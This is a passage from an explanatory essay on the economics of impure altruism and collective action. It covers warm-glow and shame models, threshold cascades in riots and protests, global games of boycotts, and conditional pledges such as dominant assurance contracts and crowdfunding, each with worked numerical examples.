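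The two theories make different predictions about large elections. A voter may think that abstaining is the ethical choice, because voting takes time and her vote is very unlikely to help anyone. Under one theory, she then has nothing to be ashamed of and stays at home. Under the other, she could still turn out if she gets a warm glow from any sacrifice that might help others.

Saito (2015), in *Impure Altruism and Impure Selfishness*, combined pride, shame and temptation in one formula. With one other person and payoffs in money, it is

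V(A) = max [ax₁ + x₂ + ba(X₁ − x₁) − s(X₂ − x₂)],

where x₁ and x₂ are what she and the other person receive, and X₁ and X₂ are the most that each could have received from the menu. The number a is the value she puts on a dollar of her own when a dollar to the other person is worth 1, and s measures shame. If b is positive, she takes pride in giving up money. If it is negative, the money she could have had tempts her. She behaves more generously in public than she would choose to in private when s is greater than −b, that is, when shame and pride together outweigh temptation.

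The formula can explain a puzzling result from experiments, by Jason Dana and colleagues among others, that let people quietly leave a dictator game. Saito reports that people who would give either a lot or a little tend to stay, while those in between leave. Suppose the game offers a choice between keeping $10 and splitting it equally, leaving pays $9, b is 0 and s is 0.6.

| Value of her own dollar (a) | Split equally | Keep $10 | Leave with $9 | Choice |
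|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 | Stays and shares |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 12 | 13.5 | Leaves |
| 4 | 25 | 37 | 36 | Stays and keeps $10 |

The woman in the middle row would share if she had to play, but would rather pay a dollar to avoid the choice. The woman in the last row feels the same shame about keeping the money, but she values a dollar more than avoiding that shame.

Because the formula is linear, an economist can work out a, b and s exactly from a person's choices of menus, which isn't possible in the other two theories. But linearity also means that removing an option she wouldn't have chosen never changes her final choice, so the formula can't explain Ferguson and Flynn's result. The formula also measures only the net effect of pride and temptation, so a person who feels both strongly could have a b of zero.

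Saito cites an experiment by Jawwad Noor and Linxia Ren as evidence of temptation. People gave away 65% of their money on average when the payment was a month away, and 38% when it was immediate. Other dictator experiments have found the opposite, so temptation may not be the usual effect.

### Experiments on menus

In *Impure motivations in social preferences* (2024), Hashidate, Kawamura and colleagues had people in France and Japan choose between menus of ways to divide money with another participant, and varied how public the later choice from the menu would be. Many people cared about more than the final division. The motives that make people prefer small menus, such as guilt, seemed stronger than those that make them prefer large ones, such as pride.

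People can prefer a smaller menu for two reasons. Reluctant givers want to remove the generous option, while givers who are tempted to be selfish want to remove the selfish one. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter has to look at which option people remove.

A preference for a large menu is ambiguous too. A person may want to keep the selfish option because she isn't sure how she will feel later. If so, she should sometimes use it, while a warm-glow giver never does. She may also just like making her own decisions. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux suggest that a taste for autonomy is one reason Swiss participants in an earlier experiment valued deciding for themselves over delegating. Adding a generous option that she won't use could test for this. Someone who values autonomy might want that option, but in Evren and Minardi's theory it would add nothing for a warm-glow giver.

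Guilt creates a deeper problem, because people can also feel guilty about which menu they choose. Suppose an experimenter offers the reluctant giver from the first table a menu that contains only "don't sign". If picking it feels like refusing, she loses 5, whereas she loses 3 if she keeps the request and signs. She therefore keeps the request, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that she doesn't mind it. Dillenberger and Sadowski avoid this problem by assuming that nobody else sees which menu a person chooses. That works for shame, but people can feel guilty in private, so Saito leaves guilt out of his model.

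Guilt may well matter more than concern about what others think. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, ran dictator games with 7,978 people. Participants were more generous when they learned how their decision would affect the other person than when they could avoid finding out. Letting strangers see the decision made hardly any difference. If most reluctant givers feel guilt, choices of menus will understate how many people would rather not face a request.

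Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, show that if a person's feelings depend on the options open to her, no set of choices can by itself reveal whether she would be happier with different options. Her choices reveal only which option she prefers given those available. Asking her to choose between two menus doesn't help, because that choice puts the contents of both within her reach. Two people could therefore make the same choices in every situation but feel differently about being in it.

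Bernheim and colleagues combined choices with reported feelings. They asked 2,740 people online how they expected to feel, such as how guilty or satisfied, if a sum were split in various ways. They estimated how much weight each feeling carried in people's choices, then applied the same weights to splits that a computer had picked. This let them compare, in dollars, the value of getting an outcome with the value of choosing it.

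Participants were better off with a given split when a computer assigned it without showing them the alternative than when they chose it themselves. Choosing the fairer split brought more pride, but people expected to be happier and more satisfied if the computer assigned it. They gained more from not having to choose when the split was unequal, so their choices made them look more concerned with fairness than they were. Some people who chose the fairer split would have preferred the computer to assign them the unequal one.

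This is evidence against the idea that people generally enjoy the freedom to be selfish, at least when dividing money with a stranger. The estimates rely on how people expected to feel, and assume that guilt or satisfaction matters as much when somebody else decides.

The experiment also included games that people could leave. People felt worse about leaving when they had chosen to leave, and worse about playing when they could have left. The second effect was usually larger, so the amount people would pay to leave understated how much they valued the chance to share. If the same is true when fundraisers come to the door, their visits do less harm than DellaVigna and colleagues estimated.

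### Compulsory schemes and the value of warm glow

Suppose a government replaces a voluntary pledge with a tax that takes from each person exactly what she was giving and spends it on the same cause. The results are identical, so the altruist is as well off as before. The warm-glow giver is worse off, and her payoff in the first table falls from 2 to −3.

The reluctant giver in that table is no better off, because signing already spared her any discomfort. A reluctant giver can gain, however, if she was giving less than she thought she should. Suppose she believes she ought to give 4 and feels discomfort equal to a quarter of the square of any shortfall. If she gives nothing, she bears 4 in discomfort, and if she gives 4, she loses 4 in money. Her best choice is to give 2, which leaves her with 1 in discomfort on top of the 2 in money. A tax of 2 takes only the money, as long as she feels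 it settles the matter and nobody asks her for the rest.

People probably feel less relief of this kind the more they think about the alternative. When Bernheim and colleagues told participants which other split the computer could have picked, they valued an unequal split no more than if they had chosen it themselves. In surveys about measures such as financial planning reminders, people also expected to benefit more if taking part was voluntary than if it was compulsory. Taxpayers usually know what they could have done with the money, so a tax may bring less relief than the computer's choice did.

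Evren and Minardi credit Peter Diamond and Andreoni, both writing in 2006, with the point that a donor's real motive can matter a great deal in judging a policy. If 1,000 warm-glow givers like the one in the table move from a pledge to a tax, they lose 5,000 units of satisfaction in total. An economist who counts warm glow will want a good reason for the change, while one who leaves it out will see no difference, since the same people pay the same amount for the same results.

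The argument for counting warm glow as a benefit is that the satisfaction is real. People pay for it, as they pay for a concert, and an economist who ignored it would record a loss for a woman who is glad she signed the pledge.

One argument against counting warm glow when comparing policies is that it can justify keeping a need unmet so that donors can enjoy meeting it. Suppose a tax would raise 4,000 for a famine and a voluntary appeal would raise 3,500. Counting the donors' satisfaction could make the appeal seem the better choice, although the people who need the food would get less. Someone can accept that warm glow is a benefit and still think it should carry little weight against hunger.

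Another difficulty is that w isn't always a pleasure. Suppose half of the 1,000 signers are warm-glow givers, who gain 1,000 in total, and half are reluctant givers, who lose 1,500. The campaign has left the signers 500 worse off, but an economist who treats every w of 5 as satisfaction will conclude that it has left them 2,000 better off.

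## How a private benefit changes participation thresholds

A private benefit can also change the choices of people who don't feel it. Someone who will sign a pledge only after twenty others have signed may end up signing because a few of those twenty enjoy it. Twenty is her participation threshold, the number or share of others who must join before she is willing to. This differs from the success threshold, which is the number of joiners the pledge needs to succeed.

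In the condition for joining, pB + w ≥ c, other people's choices determine p, the chance that one more participant decides the result. A large number of participants can also make joining safer, or make success more likely when only those who joined will benefit from it. The effect of the private benefit w is different in each case, and sometimes a tiny increase in w is enough to bring in a whole group.

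### Safety in numbers

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used riots as the main example. The police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a big crowd, so joining gets cheaper as more people join. To put this in a formula, suppose that joining pays

a·n − c + w

when n others join, where a is what each of them adds to the payoff. A person joins when this is at least zero, so her participation threshold is (c − w)/a. If a is $0.10 and c is $2, she waits for 20 others when w is zero and for 10 when w is $1. If w is at least c, she joins even if nobody else does. Granovetter called such people instigators.

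Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. This brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. But if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator riots alone, although the two crowds are otherwise identical.

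Giving everyone in the second crowd an extra private benefit of $0.10 lowers every threshold by one when a is $0.10. The two people who were waiting for two others now need only one, so they follow the instigator. That makes three participants, which is more than enough for the next person, and everyone else follows. A benefit of $0.09 would have changed nothing. Giving the $0.10 to only one of the two people with a threshold of 2 would also have been enough, because that person would follow the instigator and the other would then have the two participants they were waiting for.

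If the crowd is gathering for something harmless, such as a street party, these 100 people gain about $505 in total. Only $10 of that is their extra private benefits, and the rest comes from each other's company.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. A cascade reaches everyone if, for every number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have thresholds of L or lower. Otherwise it stops at the lowest L for which this is not true. In the second crowd it stops at one person, so slightly more enthusiasm in someone with a threshold of 60 would not raise participation.

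Participation can jump suddenly even when there is no gap in the thresholds. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the group. When their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, is below about 12 points, only a few people join, but just above that, nearly everyone does. A private benefit can cause the same kind of jump. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points, so that about 1% of a large group joins. If a higher w lowers every threshold by three points, about 3% join. If it lowers them by four points, nearly everyone joins. An organiser who tried the smaller increase and gave up would wrongly conclude that her supporters hardly cared about private benefits.

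Granovetter therefore warned against inferring people's motives from how many of them act. Chance alone can make two similar groups behave differently. Suppose 1% of a city's people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. A random crowd of 100 of them has a 37% chance of containing no instigator (someone with a threshold of 0%), in which case no one acts. If a higher w lowers every threshold by one point, 2% of the city's people are instigators, and the chance of a crowd without one falls to 13%.

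These calculations assume that nobody joins before reaching her threshold. Macy and Evtushenko let people act a little randomly, which could also represent a w that varies with mood. At one of their noise levels, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one joiner has about a 45% chance of joining in any given round, so the gap in the second crowd soon closes. They found that a small amount of randomness made the outcome more predictable and could start a cascade in a group with too few instigators.

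A temporary private benefit can have a lasting effect. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Granovetter asked what happens when a group starts with no joiners, while the economist Thomas Schelling looked for every level at which participation could settle. In the second crowd, participation can settle at 100 even without the extra ten cents, because the person with a threshold of 99 then sees 99 others taking part. If the excitement of a launch event brings everyone in, they will all stay after the excitement fades.

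A person can have a low threshold without wanting to join. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it right to commit crimes or particularly want to, but none of whom could admit this without losing status. This gave them low thresholds for stealing cars, and a cascade left most of them worse off. A campaign that spreads through a workplace because nobody dares to refuse could also leave most participants worse off.

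Measuring thresholds in advance is difficult, but Granovetter reports one attempt. David Dozier estimated how women's thresholds for adopting family planning varied with their characteristics, using data on when women in 18 Korean villages had adopted it. He then predicted adoption in five other villages. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. Some of those characteristics may have resulted from adopting family planning, which would make the predictions look better than they were.

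### Tipping points when everyone benefits

In Granovetter's crowds, only people who join gain from each other's presence, so nobody has a reason to leave joining to others. But most pledges aim at something that people who don't join will also enjoy. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) studies that situation using a game in which each person can make a fixed contribution and everyone benefits if enough people do.

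Suppose there are three people, two contributions are enough, success is worth B = 1 to each person, and joining costs c = 0.4 even if the pledge fails. Each person joins with probability q. One person's choice decides the result when exactly one of the other two joins, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). She is indifferent between joining and staying out when

2q(1 − q) = c − w.

When w = 0, the solutions are q = 0.276 and q = 0.724. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because a lone contribution achieves nothing.

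The lower solution is a tipping point. If people join with a probability slightly above 0.276, each has more than a 40% chance of deciding the result, so joining is worthwhile and more people do it. Slightly below 0.276, joining isn't worthwhile and participation falls to zero. The higher solution is stable. Above 0.724, a third contribution is so often unnecessary that people drop out, and just below 0.724, joining is worthwhile again, so participation rises. This assumes that people gradually switch to whichever choice has the higher payoff.

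A private benefit lowers the confidence the group needs to get started and raises the level at which it settles. With w at 0.1, the solutions are 0.184 and 0.816. The table shows the effect of larger benefits.

| Private benefit (w) | Tipping point | Stable joining probability | Chance of success when stable | Expected payoff per person when stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.276 | 0.724 | 81% | 0.52 |
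| 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 91% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.887 | 96% | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 99% | 0.90 |

A private benefit w of 0.1 raises each person's expected payoff by about 0.14. Only 0.08 of this is the private benefit she expects to receive, and the rest comes from others joining more often. If w reaches 0.4, the full cost of joining, there is no longer a tipping point and everyone joins.

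A small private benefit w can also make cooperation possible. A member's chance of deciding the result can't exceed 50% in this group, so if joining costs 0.55 and w is zero, the equation has no solution and nobody joins. If w is 0.1, the group can settle at a joining probability of 0.66.

A private benefit can also sustain joining as a group grows. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) prove that when the success threshold stays fixed and is higher than one, the best outcome that identical people can reach without assigning roles gets worse with every added member. In the example with a cost of 0.4, a group of seven can sustain some joining without a private benefit, but a group of eight can't. With a private benefit w of 0.1, a group of any size can. In a very large group, about 1.8 people join on average and the pledge succeeds 53%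 of the time.

This assumes that people can't agree on who will join. If they can, two of the three join and the third stays out. A w of 0.1 then changes nothing, because the third person would still lose 0.3 by joining.

People also differ in how much they enjoy joining. In 1988 Palfrey and Rosenthal studied altruism under incomplete information, where a person knows her own motives but not other people's. Suppose that w varies evenly from 0 to 0.2 and that each person knows only her own. The average is still 0.1, but compared with the case where everyone's w is exactly 0.1, the tipping point falls from 0.184 to 0.130 and the stable probability falls from 0.816 to 0.770. Variation helps a campaign to start because the first people to join are those who enjoy it most, but it limits how far the campaign spreads because the people left to join enjoy it least.

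### When nobody knows how many are needed

People who join a campaign often don't know how many others it needs. A boycott works if the share of customers who join is larger than the company can bear, and customers can only guess what that share is. Call it the company's strength. Suppose that those who join get a reward b if the boycott succeeds, such as pride in having been part of it. With very many customers, pB is negligible, so a customer joins if

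(chance of success) × b + w ≥ c.

Let b be 1, c be 0.6 and w be zero. If everyone knows that the company's strength is 20%, there are two equilibria. Either everyone joins, because success is then certain and worth more than the cost, or nobody does. Both equilibria exist at any strength between 0% and 100%, and they remain if w rises to 0.1. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2022), in *Rebel Motivations and Repression*, count the multiple equilibria and their insensitivity to such changes as faults in the corresponding model of rebellion, since it can't predict what people will do or how they will respond to a change in cost.

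The prediction becomes definite if each customer has her own slightly inaccurate estimate of the company's strength. Economists call this kind of model a global game. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced it in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied it in 1998 to regimes that fall if enough people act against them.

Suppose each customer's estimate is too high by 0 to 10 percentage points, with every error in that range equally likely, and she has no other information. If the company's true strength is 40%, the estimates run from 40% to 50%. A customer whose estimate is 43% knows that the truth lies between 33% and 43%, so she thinks there is a 70% chance that it is 40% or less. A customer whose estimate is 47% thinks there is a 30% chance. These chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across all customers.

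If customers believe that the boycott will beat any company with a strength of up to 40%, those who see at least a 60% chance of success will join. Against a company whose strength is exactly 40%, that is 40% of customers, which is just enough. No other belief of this kind holds up. If customers believed that the boycott could beat companies with a strength of up to 50%, only 40% would join against a company at that limit, and the boycott would fail. If they believed that it could only beat companies up to 30%, 40% would join against a company at that limit, so the boycott would also beat somewhat stronger ones. In general, the critical strength is

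1 − (c − w)/b.

With w at 0.1, a customer joins if she thinks the boycott has at least a 50% chance of success. The critical strength rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so any company with a strength between those values becomes beatable. Raising b by 0.1 instead would raise the critical strength only to about 0.45, because joiners get that reward only if the boycott succeeds. If w is at least c, everyone joins regardless of how likely they think success is.

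The critical strength doesn't depend on the size of the errors, because nobody knows whether she is among the most or the least optimistic. It would be the same if the errors were at most one point. News that everyone sees can undermine this uncertainty, and the two equilibria may then return.

*Inspiring Regime Change* (Morris and Shadmehr, 2023) uses a global game to study how much a leader should demand of supporters. Suppose the pride of having contributed to a success is worth at most 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. If the leader reserves that pride for people who put in at least half a unit, supporters who see at least a 50% chance of success will put in that amount. At the critical regime strength, where the revolt only just succeeds, half of all supporters take part and total effort is 0.25. Total effort would be lower if the leader demanded more, because too many people would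 drop out, or if the leader demanded less, because those who joined would contribute too little.

If meeting the demand also brings a private benefit of 0.2, whatever the result, the best demand rises to 0.6, 60% of supporters meet it, and total effort is 0.36. So a stronger private benefit lets a leader ask for more and still recruit more people. Organisers face a similar choice when they decide whether to ask for 1% or 10% of people's income. If each further unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, Morris and Shadmehr find that the leader does better by offering more pride for more effort. The most optimistic supporters then all put in the same maximum effort, and Morris and Shadmehr compare them to a revolutionary vanguard.

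### When eager joiners keep others away

In the model of the boycott, each joiner makes joining more attractive to others, so economists call the joiners complements. When each joiner makes joining less attractive, they are substitutes, and a private benefit that brings some people in can lead others to stay out.

The pledge that needs two of three people shows both effects. Suppose one of the three gets a private benefit larger than 0.4 and always joins. The pledge then needs only one of the other two. If neither planned to join, either could make the pledge succeed by joining, so "nobody else joins" is no longer an equilibrium. But each of the two is also less likely to join, with a probability of 0.6 in the symmetric equilibrium, compared with 0.724 when all three were alike. The pledge succeeds 84% of the time, up from 81%. If two of the three get such a private benefit, the third stays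 out.

In a larger group, the effect of eager joiners depends on how close a person thinks the pledge is to succeeding. In the earlier pledge that needs 100 signatures from 1,000 people, signing costs 5 and success is worth 1,000 to each person. Suppose a woman thinks each of the others has an 8% chance of signing, so she expects about 80 signatures. Her chance of deciding the result is about 0.4%, and she signs if her private benefit w is at least 0.8. If she learns that ten of the others are certain to sign, her chance of deciding the result rises to about 2.3%, and she signs without any private benefit.

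Suppose instead that she thinks each of the others has a 12% chance of signing, so she expects about 120 signatures. Without the ten enthusiasts, she signs if her w is at least 0.2. With them, her chance of deciding the result falls to about 0.05%, and she needs a w of about 4.5. A list of keen early signers therefore helps a pledge people expect to fall short, but it can discourage them from signing one they expect to succeed.

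Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024), in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, make the same distinction for protests. They find that others' participation encourages people to protest when a regime is strong and many protesters are needed to topple it, but discourages them when a regime is weak and a few are enough. They also find that people who share the same information are more willing to take part in the first case but can be less willing in the second, because each can better predict what the others will do.

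Joiners can also become substitutes when they share a reward. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr compare rebels who want to be part of history with rebels who want loot. Any number of people can be proud of the same victory, but each extra looter leaves less for the rest. With a total reward equal to the size of the population, they show that the critical strength is e^(−c) for looters and 1 − c for proud rebels, where c is the cost of joining. If the cost is 0.6, these are 0.55 and 0.4. The looters' critical strength is higher because they each get more when only some people join. A private benefit of 0.1 raises the two values to 0.61 and 0.5. The increase is smaller for looters because every rebel who joins for the private benefit reduces the others' shares.

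Some people take part only when participation is neither too low nor too high. Granovetter suggests that a cautious person might join a riot when half the crowd has joined, and leave when 90% have, for fear that so large a riot would bring reprisals. If a crowd includes such people, participation may never reach a stable level.

### Evidence from protests

Many models of protest assume that people are more willing to join when they expect more people to join. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption with more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong before the democracy march then held there every 1 July. A week before the march, the students reported whether they planned to go and how many of their classmates they expected to go. The day before, the researchers told a random selection of the students how many of their classmates planned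 to go. After the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

When students learned their classmates' true plans, those who had underestimated them expected higher turnout and became less likely to march, while those who had overestimated them expected lower turnout and became more likely to march. On average, then, these students treated other people's participation as a substitute for their own. The usual concerns about such experiments would predict the opposite, since students who took a high figure as a sign of how good the cause was, or of what the experimenters wanted, should have become more likely to go. Turnout was self-reported, but a separate check suggested that the students answered sensitive political questions honestly.

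Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. First, if a march needs a certain size to succeed, each person is less necessary when more people go. This is hard to believe of students who cared only about themselves, because the march had drawn hundreds of thousands of people in some years and one person's chance of deciding its success was negligible. But students who cared more about other people were more likely to march, and for them even a small chance might be reason enough to go. Second, a bigger march might make a crackdown more likely. Third, marching with few others may be a stronger sign of conviction, in which case w itself shrinks as the march grows, as image benefits can. In support of this, students who marched after learning that turnout would be low had friends with more extreme political views than other marchers did.

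In each of these explanations, some students were close enough to indifferent that news about others could change their minds. A student whose w exceeded her cost at any turnout would have marched whatever she heard about others.

A study by Ruben Enikolopov and co-authors, cited by Basak and colleagues, found that the spread of an online social network in Russia increased protest turnout. This seems to contradict the Hong Kong result, but people also learn from a social network when and where to meet, and what there is to protest about, so the study can't isolate the effect of expecting more people to turn out. Even if that effect was positive in Russia, both findings could be right. Cantoni and colleagues expect joiners to be substitutes in long-running movements under partly democratic governments, and complements in a single confrontation that will either bring down a dictator or end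 in defeat.

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why some of these confrontations surprise almost everyone. Macy and Evtushenko mention his explanations of the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In Kuran's model, people who hate a regime pretend to support it because they fear it. Pretending is uncomfortable, and opposing the regime becomes safer as more people do it openly. A protester escapes the discomfort whether or not the regime falls, so this relief acts as w. The more people hate pretending, the lower their thresholds, but nobody can see anyone else's threshold. A regime can therefore look secure until a slightly larger w, or one more instigator, starts a cascade. This makes revolutions hard to predict, and the model is also hard to test, because researchers usually learn people's thresholds only from the order in which they joined.

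A theory is easier to test if it specifies what w depends on. In a model by Francesco Passarelli and Guido Tabellini, which Morris and Shadmehr describe, people get an expressive benefit from rioting that depends on the gap between what a policy gives them and what they think is fair. If that is right, a concession that narrows the gap should raise participation thresholds even if it doesn't make protest more dangerous or less likely to succeed.

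Morris and Shadmehr doubt that expressive benefits are enough to sustain a movement. They rely on the political scientist Elisabeth Wood, who interviewed insurgents during and after the civil war in El Salvador and found that many took pride in "being part of the making of history". Wood called this pride "pleasure in agency". A person feels it even if her own effect on the result was tiny, but only if the movement succeeds, so in the boycott model it belongs in b. The interviews are good evidence that people felt this pride but weaker evidence that they joined for it, since anyone looking back on a long war may emphasise what it achieved.

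Morris and Shadmehr also argue that movements with no prospect of success die out, because the satisfaction of taking part in a failure is worth less than the cost of taking part. George Washington thought that "the honor of making a brave defense" wasn't enough to keep men fighting when success was very doubtful. Recruitment for the American Revolution picked up after the victory at Trenton, which made success look more likely. If w had exceeded c for the new recruits, they would have enlisted before the battle, but w needn't have been zero. A man with a substantial w would have needed less encouragement from Trenton than a man with none.

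## Conditional pledges and when the benefit is paid

In most of the pledges discussed so far, people who join pay the cost c even if too few others join. Under a conditional pledge, they pay only if enough people sign. This lowers the private benefit that a cautious person needs before she signs, and it also makes it matter when she receives that benefit.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town on a flood plain. A dike six feet high will save the town, and a lower one is useless. A resident who helps the others build the dike gets a payoff of 900. If the others build it without her, she gets 950. If she works and they don't, she loses 100.

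Fear of wasted effort alone can make the project fail. A town where nobody would knowingly free ride could still flood if everyone expected the others to stay at home.

Now suppose the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up. Before the announcement, a resident who expected nobody else to come needed a private benefit w of 100 to join. Now she needs none, because she no longer fears wasting her effort. A resident who expects the others to build the dike still needs a w of 50, because she is still tempted to free ride.

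For a conditional pledge, the condition for joining becomes

pB + w ≥ rc,

where r is the chance that the pledge succeeds if this person signs. In the earlier pledge that needs 100 signatures from 1,000 people, signing cost 5 and success was worth 1,000 to each person. A woman who expected about 80 signatures needed a w of 0.8. If she owes the 5 only on success, her expected cost falls to about 0.09 and she needs no private benefit. A woman who expected about 120 signatures needed a w of 0.2, and she still needs about 0.1, because she will almost certainly have to pay.

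### Refunds

A refund also makes it easier for a group to get started. In the three-person pledge from the last section, two contributions were enough, success was worth 1 to each person and joining cost 0.4. Without refunds, joining was worthwhile only if each of the others joined with probability at least 0.276. If a lone contributor gets her 0.4 back, joining is worthwhile at any probability between zero and 0.75, so there is no tipping point. The group settles where each person joins with probability 0.75, and the pledge succeeds 84% of the time, up from 81% without refunds.

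The tipping point can return if signing itself has a cost that nobody refunds, such as a walk to the town hall. With a signing cost of 0.02, it occurs at a probability of about 0.017. Tabarrok makes the same point about a dike that needs everyone's help. If agreeing has a small cost, a resident who expects one neighbour to refuse will refuse too. Any private benefit above 0.02 from the act of signing would remove the tipping point again.

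Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let people choose how much to offer. Suppose a streetlight costs 100 and three neighbours value it at 60, 50 and 40. If they offer 40, 35 and 25, nobody wants to change her offer, because offering less would lose her a light worth more than she is paying, and offering more would gain her nothing. The same is true of any offers that add up to 100, as long as nobody offers more than the light is worth to her.

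It is also a Nash equilibrium for nobody to offer anything, because no neighbour would pay 100 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming that people allow for a small chance that others will make mistakes. An offer costs nothing unless the other offers make up the rest, so a neighbour may as well make one in case they do. They proved that the remaining outcomes are exactly the core, meaning the outcomes that no group of neighbours could improve on by acting on its own.

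The proof assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else values the light, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. A neighbour who doesn't know this may offer less than she could and accept some risk that the light never goes up.

### Bonuses for a failed pledge

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus for signers if the pledge fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) uses the example of a good that is worth $100 to each person and costs each signer $80. Suppose that ten people must all sign, and that an entrepreneur promises $5 to each signer if anyone refuses. A person who signs gains $20 if the other nine also sign and $5 if any of them refuses, while a person who refuses gains nothing. Each person should therefore sign whatever they expect the others to do, so everybody signs and the entrepreneur never pays a bonus.

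If the contract needs only six of the ten, exactly six sign in equilibrium and the other four free ride. But anyone who expects the contract to fail still wants to sign and collect the bonus, so a shared expectation of failure would prove wrong.

The scheme works less well when the entrepreneur doesn't know what the good is worth to each person. Tabarrok considers a good that costs nothing to make and that people value at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1. The entrepreneur earns most by requiring about half the people to sign, on terms that only the half with the higher valuations will accept. The contract then succeeds only about half the time. The LessWrong forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good highly enough.

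In a large group, one signature almost never decides the result, so signing is mostly a bet that the contract will fail. Tabarrok finds that the bonus paid to signers on failure then has to be about as large as the price. With a bonus that large, anyone who thinks failure is more likely than success will want to sign for the money, whether or not she wants the good.

### Benefits paid on signing and benefits paid on success

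A person who gets a private benefit as soon as she signs can be in the same position as someone who signs for a bonus. Suppose a woman doesn't care whether a pledge succeeds, gets a benefit of 1 from signing it, and will owe 50 if it takes effect. She signs if she thinks success is less than 2% likely, because she then expects to owe less than 1, and refuses if she thinks it is more likely.

If the benefit comes only on success, perhaps as pride in having been part of it, she never signs, because the pledge brings her nothing if it fails and leaves her 49 worse off if it succeeds. The table compares the two cases with a bonus of 1 for a failed pledge.

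| When she receives the benefit of 1 | Success 1% likely | Success 2% likely | Success 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| On signing | 0.50 | 0 | −4.00 |
| Only on success | −0.49 | −0.98 | −4.90 |
| Only on failure | 0.49 | −0.02 | −4.10 |

Someone who signs a conditional pledge resembles Tullock's voter, who supports a costly policy because her vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. The signer risks little because the whole pledge is unlikely to succeed.

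This makes the number of signatures hard to interpret. Suppose a pledge needs 100 signatures, and 1,000 people are all like the woman in the illustration. If nobody else signed, each of them would want to sign, since the pledge could not succeed. If many others signed, each would want to stay out. Each is indifferent when the pledge would have a 2% chance of success if she signed, which happens when about 80 people sign on average. The organisers would then see about 80 of the 100 signatures they need, even though none of the signers wants the pledge to succeed.

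If the organisers raised the threshold to 200, about 174 people would sign on average. The extra people would sign only because signing had become safer. None of these people would sign an unconditional pledge costing 50, or a conditional one whose only private benefit came if it succeeded.

An organiser could look for people who enjoy only the signing by announcing good news about the pledge's chances. These people should lose interest, while those who want the pledge to succeed, or who expect to enjoy its success, have less reason to fear a shortfall and may become keener to sign. The test isn't decisive, because someone who wants the goal may also lose interest if she decides that her signature is no longer needed.

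A benefit paid only on success gives people no reason to sign if they expect nobody else to. Zhang (2026), in *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, finds this in a model of computer operators who must reserve costly capacity before a shared task. If the task needs at least two contributors, no reward paid only on success, however large, rules out the equilibrium in which nobody takes part, because one operator can't earn it alone. Zhang suggests paying operators for their preparation before the task succeeds. The pleasure of signing a pledge can also give people a reason to sign even if nobody else does, provided it outweighs the drawbacks of signing, but it may attract people who hope the pledge will fail.

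### Crowdfunding

The website Kickstarter runs conditional pledges on a large scale. An entrepreneur describes a product, sets a price and a funding target, and usually has 30 days to reach it. Kickstarter collects the money only if pledges reach the target.

In Strausz (2017), *A Theory of Crowdfunding*, the main advantage of this arrangement is that it reveals demand before anyone invests. Suppose a board game costs $6,000 to develop and $40 a copy to make, and each buyer would pay $100, so the project needs 100 buyers to break even. If the target is $10,000 and only 70 people pledge, the campaign fails and nobody loses money. An entrepreneur who had invested first and then found 70 buyers would have lost $1,800.

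Backers in reward crowdfunding are mostly customers. They get the product only if the campaign succeeds, and someone who doesn't want it has little reason to pledge, so pledges are better evidence of demand than signatures on a petition. But pledges can understate demand because, as Strausz notes, once a campaign has reached its target, a buyer can stop pledging and wait to buy the finished product. Consistent with this, Ethan Mollick found that successful projects tend to pass their targets by small margins, although an entrepreneur's friends could produce the same pattern by topping up a campaign that is close to its target.

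Strausz argues that this waiting protects buyers from fraud. An entrepreneur who disappears with the pledges gives up the later sales, and since she doesn't know how large they would have been, she can't tell exactly when disappearing would be profitable. The protection is limited, because if the temptation to take the money is strong, the target has to be higher than the project needs, and some worthwhile projects fail.

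Hurkens and Ellman (2018), in a comment on *A Theory of Crowdfunding*, reject the claim that crowdfunding is the best possible arrangement. They say the claim depends on an untenable condition, which in effect lets buyers back out after learning the entrepreneur's costs. Without that condition, a design that tolerates some risk of fraud can raise both profit and welfare, and the best design generally has to hide information, including prices, from buyers. Their objection does not affect the simpler point that conditional pledges reveal demand.

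### A letter that stays secret until enough people sign

Signing can also be risky because an employer or a hostile public may punish the signers it can identify. A refund doesn't help them, because nobody can make a signer anonymous again. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, studies a letter whose administrator keeps the signatures secret until enough people have signed, then publishes them all together. If too few sign, none are published.

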